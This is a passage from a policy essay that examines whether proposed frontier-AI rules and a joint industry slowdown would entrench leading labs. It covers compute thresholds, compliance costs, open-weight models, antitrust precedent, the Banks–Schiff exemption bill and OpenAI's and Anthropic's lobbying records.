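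Of these designs, the European one is the most likely to cover a challenger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model it released in 2024, when Mistral was much smaller than Google. Mistral still raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began to apply. One company's success is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the duties to ruin Mistral.

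Nobody can yet say whom OpenAI's proposals would cover. The company published a policy blueprint in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint gives far more detail on overriding state law than on how its thresholds are defined.

### The draft that Sacks attacked

The bill that Sacks said would cover most of Silicon Valley is a 37-page discussion draft, last edited on 29 September. The word "Anthropic" appears nowhere in it (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon acknowledged the draft. He described it in a statement as the company's June framework turned into legislative language for a few congressional offices (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable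 and Troubling*).

The draft covers more developers than Anthropic proposed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed duties only for developers that pass both a compute threshold and a financial test. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties, however large its model. Under the draft, anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP is a "frontier developer", and revenue determines the tier. The heavy duties, such as paying outside evaluators to grade the models every 180 days, apply to the biggest laboratories. Still, Sacks was right that the draft's definition reaches further than Anthropic's talk of exempting small companies suggests.

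David Sacks was also right that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low. The leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times as much, as he pointed out in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), so the rules could also cover companies that start from somebody else's model.

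Cursor, the coding company that built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, may be an example. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Cursor executive said in March 2026 that this base accounted for about a quarter of the computation in the company's finished model. That would make the total about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the draft's line but well below California's. Cursor's annualised revenue passed $500 million in 2025, so it could fall in the upper tier with OpenAI. It could afford the evaluators, but most people would hardly call it a frontier laboratory.

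Chen Yuli (2026), writing about the draft on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts only five companies that meet both tests in Anthropic's framework: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That looks low, since Microsoft and Amazon also train large models and spend billions on AI. Chen thinks the thresholds are cleverly placed because they exempt most start-ups for now but would require any later challenger to buy a very expensive "ticket". But a challenger wouldn't need the ticket until it had $500 million in sales or a billion-dollar research budget, and by then it could afford one.

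Anthropic has raised the revenue cut-off in its proposed rules, which favours start-ups. In July 2025 it suggested a cut-off of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). A year later the revenue figure was five times higher. A company trying to burden small rivals would presumably not have raised it.

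The word "eventually" in Sacks's complaint matters because computation may get cheaper. If its price falls by 30 per cent a year, a training run that costs $12 million today will cost about $2 million in five years, and a fixed compute threshold will catch many more companies. Anthropic's framework addresses this by asking an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The draft is more rigid elsewhere. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complains that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. If changing the compute threshold also took an act of Congress, start-ups could wait a long time for relief.

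Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too easy on developers. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would be bad for safety, but they would also do little to raise rivals' costs. An official would also find it hard to use the draft to stop a competitor. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the first suspension would last 45 days. Chen notes that no AI incident disclosed so far would have met that standard. The draft's faults look more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens its regulation, than like an attempt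 to keep competitors out.

### What it costs to cross the line

A compute threshold can be turned into dollars:

*cost* = *FLOP* ÷ (*useful operations per second* × 3,600) × *price per chip-hour*

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a typical training run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. The newer B200 is rated a little over twice as fast, so at the same efficiency it would perform about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Rental prices vary a good deal, and the table assumes $4 an hour for the B200.

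| Training run | H100 at $2 an hour | B200 at $4 an hour | A $10 million compliance bill as a share of the B200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | $12 million | 81% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | $123 million | 8% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.8% |

These costs cover only the final run. Salaries, failed runs and experiments can easily cost more, so the last column overstates the percentages of a developer's whole budget. Including them would not change the ratio between the rows, and $10 million would still be a serious obstacle for a company at 10²⁵ but negligible for one at 10²⁷.

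The difference is larger still as a share of revenue. A $10 million cost would equal all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, 20 per cent for one with $50 million, and 2 per cent for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year by the middle of 2026, according to R&D World, so the same cost would be about 0.02 per cent of it.

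The $10 million figure is invented, and most published estimates concern other rules. The think tank CEPS and its partners estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Testing a frontier model for biological or hacking dangers is much harder. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone used about $400,000 of computing credits.

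Assuming that every firm pays the same bill also exaggerates the gap between small and large firms, because auditors charge less to examine a simple business. In 2004 the smallest American public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, and the largest paid 13 cents, according to the US Government Accountability Office. That ratio of about nine to one is still large, but it is far below the thousands to one that a flat bill implies.

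The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 to companies of almost every size, gives better evidence for the critics. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers in the weeks after it took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. Google was hurt less than its smaller rivals. Rebecca Janssen and co-authors estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of the lost apps may have handled people's data carelessly, and websites later went back to using more suppliers. Still, the GDPR shows that a digital rule with no effective size threshold can make a market more concentrated.

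Start-ups dispute that a threshold solves the problem. Lawfare credits the $500 million thresholds with shielding smaller laboratories but reports that start-ups expect higher burdens anyway. They have some reason to, because a covered developer can pass its costs on to the companies that buy its models, and a bank or hospital may demand from an exempt supplier the same paperwork that the law requires from OpenAI. These costs are still smaller than the ones a start-up would bear if the law covered it.

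### The duties in Amodei's November outline

Risk assessments, licensed tests and embedded evaluators are mostly fixed costs, so they are a heavier burden for any smaller developer the law covers. The waiting period would instead fall hardest on a company whose own models are the best research tools available, because a developer could sell its new model during the wait, subject to the safety tests, but not use it for research. A newcomer that relies on older models or rents someone else's would lose very little. That makes the rule an unlikely request from leaders trying to hold back followers.

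Testing before release could cost a newcomer more than the fee, because it may have to wait for an evaluator. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and must wait two months. The delay costs it $40 million, four times the illustrative compliance bill, while a large rival still has older models to sell. Small meatpackers faced a similar danger when the government had too few inspectors to send one to every plant. The framework acknowledges that a mature market in independent evaluation does not yet exist, and it suggests public or pooled funding to build one. Licensing evaluators before there are enough of them would favour developers who already have evaluators on site.

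Capability thresholds could help either the leading companies or their competitors. A limit that stops only the most advanced models would give followers time to catch up. But if the law exempted the leaders' existing models that had already exceeded the limit, newcomers would face a test that those models did not. Yandle found this pattern in environmental law, where new plants often faced stricter standards than old ones. Amodei's outline would avoid this if the agency applied each threshold to existing models too.

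### Open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights can do much of what the proposals require. They can test a model before release, describe its risks, give evaluators access and guard the weights during training, so they can comply with SB 53. They have trouble with duties that assume they still control the model after release, because they can't monitor users, switch the model off, correct copies that people have already downloaded or stop users from removing safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

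The framework doesn't forbid open weights. It treats theft of weights as an incident, but that doesn't cover a developer publishing its own. Other clauses would be much harder for open developers to satisfy. In extreme cases an agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which would be impossible once the weights were published. Evaluators would also judge the danger that remains after counting a developer's safeguards, and an open model would usually do worse on that test than a closed one with the same abilities, so a standard that is the same for everyone could still block mainly open releases.

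Critics such as Sacks see that as shutting out the closed laboratories' cheapest competitors. The framework also proposes channels for large developers to warn the government and one another about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is among the cheapest ways for a newcomer to catch up, and many makers of open models have used it. The warnings may protect trade secrets and national security, but they would also protect the leaders' market position.

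Safety advocates answer that a stranger can do the same things with a model whatever the size or motive of its publisher. VandeHei and Allen report that these advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. On this view, the exemptions for small developers were made for the sake of competition and may be dangerous, because a start-up with no revenue could publish a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A rule based only on danger would cover that start-up, but it would also give Sacks a stronger case that the rule hurts small companies.

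Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators look at marginal risk, the extra harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and a search engine. This is a sensible test, and its result depends on how capable the model is. An open model that writes ordinary code adds little danger, but one that could run an attack like the one on Hugging Face might add a great deal, and nobody could recall it once it was released.

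Better drafting can remove some of the conflict. California's failed bill SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, and after open-source developers protested, its author limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Technical work may also help. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and co-authors removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data, which made it hard to teach the model the subject later, even in long attempts. But Rijo reports that California's governor has had officials study a working kill switch, and if regulators insist on one, the makers of the most capable open models will have to close them or stop making them.

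A US law would also have limited reach, because many of the best open models are Chinese and copies are already on computers all over the world. Congress could bar American companies from hosting or selling these models, but it could not retrieve the copies. A rule that bound only American publishers would leave the market for open models to their Chinese competitors.

### How much the cost of chips already excludes

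Defenders of the rules reply that hardly anyone can afford to compete at the frontier anyway. A company that can't find $1.2 billion for a training run is not kept out by a $10 million evaluation. This argument is convincing about fees if the rules apply only to models around 10²⁷ FLOP. It is less convincing about a power to stop training, because investors who would accept another $10 million in costs might not accept the risk that officials will halt the whole project.

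The reply also depends on challengers spending as much as the leaders, and the most surprising ones have spent less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research, but the model came close to the best American ones of its time. By the same rule of thumb as for Kimi, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Efficient challengers can therefore stay under the thresholds for now, which helps competition but worries people who think such models are dangerous.

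### Which designs would favour incumbents

Rules would be most likely to protect Anthropic and OpenAI if they put the same fixed duties on every developer above a low compute threshold and kept that threshold unchanged as computation got cheaper. The EU's threshold partly fits this description, although the Commission can raise it. A requirement to control every copy of a model would protect the two companies even more, because an open-weight publisher couldn't comply however much it spent. A shortage of licensed evaluators would also protect them, though unintentionally.

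SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act are much less of a threat to small companies, because their expensive duties apply only to large developers. Anthropic's June framework would burden start-ups even less, and Cimino could have resolved much of Sacks's complaint by copying the framework's double test into the draft. The drawback of such exemptions is that a law excluding every company without revenue will eventually exclude one with a dangerous model.

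Capability tests would deal with that company directly, and the framework suggests moving towards them as training gets cheaper. But somebody has to test a model to learn whether the rule covers it, so small developers could have to pay for tests that show they are exempt. The state could test doubtful cases for free and charge large developers for the testing. A levy of 0.02 per cent of revenue would cost Anthropic about $10 million a year and a start-up with $10 million in sales about $2,000.

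## Would a joint slowdown work as a cartel?

Exempting small developers would ease much of the worry about barriers to entry, but a slowdown could hurt customers even if it kept no one out of the market. If the leading companies agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers may wait longer for better ones while paying the same price. In September Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to The Alpena News.

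### Why the Sherman Act might forbid a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

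Slower improvement can amount to a price rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition would double what a $20 subscription can do within a year, and that a joint slowdown would limit the gain to 50 per cent. The subscription costs $20 either way, but customers would effectively pay $13.33 for last year's capabilities under the slowdown, a third more than the $10 they would pay under competition.

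Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The western railways had lost the *Trans-Missouri* case in 1897 on similar grounds, after arguing that the rates they had agreed on were reasonable.

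Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the worst harms would fall on people who aren't their customers. This distinction is weaker than it seems, since a badly built bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

Judges have seen companies use safety as a pretext. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that the national electrical code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the fire safety association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. The proposal to approve it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled against one of the steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

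### What companies may do without an exemption

Any company may slow down alone for any reason, because section 1 applies only to agreements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the release of a new model on 28 September, and that Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Slowing down in this way is lawful if OpenAI decided to do it alone, but could be illegal if it had promised Anthropic that it would.

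Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. The Supreme Court protected such lobbying in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which truckers sued the eastern railways over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. Felstead notes that if Congress then required a slowdown, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy.

Sharing safety findings is usually lawful too, though companies do less of it than they could. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already arranges some exchanges. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The Forum's director told Congress that its members had discussed how to spot distillation, but that antitrust law had kept them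 from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports this testimony. Its authors' institute supports an exemption bill and gave input to the bill's sponsors, but the article concedes that rivalry between the companies may also explain some of their reluctance.

A pause triggered by test results may or may not break antitrust law, depending on how companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop. The risk is greater if every company signs a contract with the same auditor, and greatest if the companies make promises to one another. The promises,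 notices and checks that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, and that the agreement will make their subscriptions less valuable.

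The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement to slow down without regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through deals among themselves.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that an agreement exists. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and the replies to Amodei on 12 September committed nobody to anything specific. But an agreement does not have to be written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and proposed restrictions on cheap cinemas. The distributors went along with it, and the Supreme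 Court held that this was enough to establish a conspiracy. Amodei's essay was an equally open invitation, but the distributors had been invited to do something specific and then did it. The case against the AI companies would therefore be much stronger if they later slowed down by similar amounts.

No ruling appears to have come by early December 2026.

### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the results. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of this.

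Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. None of the reported commitments limits how fast anyone may improve a model, so the accord looks much more like a shared safety standard than a limit on output. On the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

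The president's approval would not have made a slowdown legal anyway. During the Depression, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued in court that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. Trump told reporters that the AI companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They could probably police one another's safety audits lawfully, but enforcing limits on how fast each company develops AI might be illegal.

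### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress could settle the matter by passing an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create one in July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, but it had not become law by early December. A summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation of American models, but the bill's text covers considerably more than that.

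The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, has two exemptions. One would let companies share information and help one another with listed dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those dangers. The second exemption would cover a joint slowdown, whereas Amodei's September essay asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

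Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed danger. Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which danger they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its permission. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to make the listed dangers worse overall. A genuine safety agreement could therefore continue even if it cost customers a lot of money.

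Customers might never hear of the agreement, because the government would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to seek such a court order. People could still sue over conduct the bill does not exempt, but that would be hard if they didn't know about the agreement.

The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn each other about hackers. That law includes a sentence specifying that it does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, or exchanging customer lists or plans for future competition. The bill's version omits customer lists and future plans, probably because companies can't coordinate a delay without discussing their plans. It also applies only to information sharing. A price agreement would hardly pass the exclusive-purpose test, so this gap is less serious than it seems, but it would be easy to close.

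Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and have been consulting on new ones since February 2026. Guidance can be ready sooner than a law and is easier to correct. But Just Security's article points out that guidance would not stop lawsuits by customers or claims under state law, and the subscribers' case shows this risk is real.

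### Objections from left and right

Hanley and Rao dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse in an article for the liberal *Washington Monthly*, but they also proposed an alternative structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson makes a similar complaint in The Alpena News. He thinks the best evidence against Amodei is the statement in Amodei's own essay that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions. Erickson takes this to mean Amodei knows that the discussions would otherwise break the law. Erickson is right about the legal problem, but a company with an honest reason to coordinate would face it too, and would also need to ask. Asking openly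 doesn't prove that the companies are honest either, since the railways openly asked Congress to legalise their pools.

Erickson also complained that the September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm. Amodei's November outline addressed this by keeping companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. Erickson's other objection, that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors to check on the company, is still unanswered. That objection matters more for a joint slowdown than for an ordinary audit, because the same evaluators would tell each company whether its rivals had kept their word.

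### Pacing compared with a railway pool

Railway pools are the closest historical parallel to a joint slowdown.

| | Railway pool in the 1880s | Joint AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| What members restrict | Rates, and each railway's share of the traffic | How fast models improve |
| How a member can cheat | Secret rebates | Secret training, or secret use of a new model for research |
| Who enforces it | Nobody, since courts ignored the contracts | Nobody if it is voluntary, an agency if Congress passes a law |
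| Who loses | Shippers on routes where railways competed | Customers who would have had better models sooner |
| Which outsiders gain | New railways and lake ships | Developers who have not agreed to slow down |

In a joint slowdown, the AI companies would still compete on price and for customers, which members of a railway pool had agreed not to do. But they would be agreeing to limit their technology, whereas a pool left the railways free to build faster trains. Competition authorities object to agreements that hold back technology as well as to price-fixing. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

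Those cases are closer to pacing than the pools were, but the carmakers held back technology that protected bystanders, while the AI companies say they would hold back abilities that endanger bystanders. Customers would lose something from pacing either way. Everyone else would gain if Amodei is right about the danger, but if Sacks is right, hardly anyone would gain except the companies.

Cheating would be easier to detect than it was in the 1880s, at least for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Evaluators inside a company could also notice such a run. Work on better training methods would be much harder to detect, because a few researchers can do it with ordinary-looking experiments. An AI company whose rival suddenly improved could be as unsure of the reason as a pool member whose traffic fell. Good verification would make a slowdown more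 stable, whether the companies wanted it for safety or for profit.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

A slowdown could save the leading companies a lot of money. Suppose four equal companies each spend $40 billion a year developing models. If only one cut its spending to $20 billion, it might lose customers worth $30 billion, so it keeps spending. If all four cut together, none loses customers to the others and each saves $20 billion. These figures are invented, but any industry that spends heavily to take customers from rivals has the same incentive. The saving would depend on the rule. A cap on computing power for research, which Amodei floated in September, would cut spending directly, but under a capability threshold a company might spend just as much making its model safe enough to pass.

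The rule would also determine whether the leading companies kept their order. Amodei has proposed both a speed limit and a ceiling on ability. Under a speed limit that made every company move at half speed, the one in front would stay in front. Under a ceiling, the leader would reach the permitted level first and wait while the others caught up. A company seeking only to protect its lead should therefore prefer a speed limit.

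Companies outside the agreement could do better than anyone in it. The Frontier Model Forum's director estimated that American models were only 4 to 6 months ahead of foreign ones, down from 12 to 18. His members want help against distillation and so have a reason to stress how little lead remains, but Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap between closed and open-weight models in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. If the leaders' lead is *L* months and they slow to a fraction *s* of their normal pace while followers continue at full pace, the lead disappears after

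*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

If the American companies had a lead of 5 months, they would lose it in 10 months at half their normal pace, or in 20 months at three quarters. Followers might slow down as they got closer, because many of them learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Even so, the year or two that Amodei wants could use up most of the American companies' lead. Anthropic recognised this in June, when it said it would expect to pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a pause had to include several countries.

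A slowdown that bound only the leading American companies would help their competitors catch up, which is a serious problem for the cartel theory. Erickson writes that the gap between open and closed models will close "unless Washington keeps it open", but such a slowdown would close it faster. Outsiders weakened the railway pools in the same way. To work as a cartel, the leaders would also have to hold the followers back, through a treaty with China, limits on open-weight models or measures against distillation. Some of these measures would also make a sincere slowdown safer, so a company's request for them does not show whether it wants a sincere slowdown or a cartel.

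Delaying releases would suit the leading companies far better than delaying training. Just Security's article suggests that American companies might jointly limit new models to trusted partners for a while, so that Chinese developers could not distil them. Ordinary customers would have to wait and followers would have less to copy, but each leader could keep using its best model to build the next one. This might be worth doing if a model were a dangerous hacking tool. But it would slow the public's access to AI more than AI development, and the Banks–Schiff bill would allow it on the same terms as a pause in training. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, restricts research and not sales.

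### What would separate a safety agreement from a cartel

Four conditions would make a joint slowdown hard to use as a cartel. Someone outside the industry would verify that the companies had restricted what they said they would, and that the danger they named was real. A government body would approve the agreement and supervise it. The companies would make no agreement about prices, customers or market shares. And the agreement would expire on a fixed date unless the government renewed it.

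The Banks–Schiff bill only partly meets these conditions. It requires no outside verification and sets no end date for either an agreement or the exemption. The Justice Department would receive a notice but would not have to approve anything, and the explicit ban on price-fixing does not cover agreements to delay.

Congress has written a stricter exemption before. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets competitors cooperate in an emergency through "voluntary agreements", as makers and distributors of medical supplies did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and an agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. An AI version would probably need a faster decision than officials usually manage and a shorter term, since five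 years is a very long time in this industry.

Supervision without an end date has a poor record. In 1948 Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto, exempting railways and trucking companies from antitrust law when they set rates together under agreements approved by the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission approved these agreements readily, and Congress did not seriously cut back the exemption until 1980.

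## What the companies' lobbying and conduct show about motive

The companies' motives would matter much less if outsiders verified a slowdown and a government body supervised it. No law requires either yet, so legislators have to decide how far to trust the companies asking to slow down. The best evidence is how those companies acted when a rule or a pause would cost them money.

If the critics are right, a leading developer should back expensive rules that also apply to smaller companies, and oppose exempting them. It should accept a burden more readily when its rivals have to bear it too. A developer that fears its own technology should back rules that bind the largest companies, object to loopholes, and sometimes accept a burden that nobody else bears. A third possibility, often left out of the argument about capture, is that a company wants little regulation and a good reputation. Such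 a company would praise regulation in general and oppose most actual bills.

| | Wants protection from rivals | Fears the technology | Wants little regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws it backs | Costly ones that reach smaller developers | Ones that bind the largest developers, itself included | Broad principles, or a mild federal law that overrides the states |
| Details it fights | Exemptions for small firms | Loopholes and weak enforcement | Audits, penalties and liability |
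| Costs it accepts | Those its rivals must also bear | Some that it bears alone | Small or temporary ones |

Writers who would judge the rules and ignore the companies' motives make no prediction about how the companies will lobby or behave. For them, the record is mainly useful for showing whose draft rules need the closest reading.

### OpenAI on licences

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that powerful AI systems should need a licence from a new agency. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes him as saying the agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Critics have cited the proposal ever since, because a licence is an obvious barrier to entry.

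OpenAI had also been asking the European Union for lighter treatment. In September 2022 it sent officials a paper on the draft AI Act, according to Billy Perrigo's "OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation" (*Time*, 2023). Some lawmakers wanted to class general-purpose AI as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties on documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The final Act took roughly that approach and gave general-purpose models their own, lighter duties. The month he testified to the Senate, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, then took this back within days.

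Someone who honestly thought GPT-3 harmless and a much stronger successor dangerous could ask for light duties on existing products and a licence for future ones, but so would a company that wanted protection from newcomers. Altman's later testimony is more informative. In May 2025, under an administration that disliked AI regulation, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* describes this as a turn to opposing all meaningful regulation. Neither fear of the models, which had become more capable since 2023, nor a wish for a licence that would shut out rivals explains the change. He seems to have wanted little regulation and good relations with whoever was in power.

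OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. In June it said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, a day before Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November Altman and Brockman were proposing limits that developers would agree on among themselves. The attack on Hugging Face came between OpenAI's June statement and this proposal, and may have changed their minds. But OpenAI has changed its position so often that its current one may change again.

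### Two California bills

California's legislature made the companies take sides on specific bills. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a much milder bill.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to let compliance with federal or European rules count instead |
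| Google | Opposed it | Gave no endorsement; trade groups that it helps to fund criticised the bill |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once it was law |

The critics' theory does not explain the companies' positions on SB 1047 well. Early versions of the bill included a shutdown requirement that makers of open-weight models could not have met, so Meta, which published open weights, had an obvious reason to object. OpenAI and Google sold closed models and should have welcomed the bill if they wanted to hurt open competitors, but both opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill, although his AI company was then a latecomer trying to catch up.

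Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power under the bill to penalise a developer before any harm had happened, and to drop a planned state agency. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should leave companies room to experiment. The bill's author accepted many of the requests, and Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The argument may have been right, but the changes also made the bill easier on the company. A company seeking to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for such changes, though one that was very afraid of AI might have wanted the stricter version.

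Supporting SB 53 required less of Anthropic, because it already published a safety plan. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer suggests, much as Karpf does, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. This fits Anthropic's position on SB 53 quite well. But the law exempts smaller developers from the heavier duties, so any advantage Anthropic gained was mainly over companies of its own size that had to catch up: OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

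The companies also differ on whether federal law should override state law. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal law that would do so for AI. Amodei publicly opposed a ban on state laws that summer, when Congress was offering no federal rules in return, and he opposed broad federal preemption again in November. Futurism reports that administration figures frequently attacked him over his criticism of the ban. A company that wanted to avoid conflict, or to follow a single set of national rules, would have sided with OpenAI. But the draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in the autumn was weaker than Amodei's own proposals and let evaluators certify themselves. This suggests that Anthropic will accept weaker rules than he argues for in his essays.

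### The rival political funds

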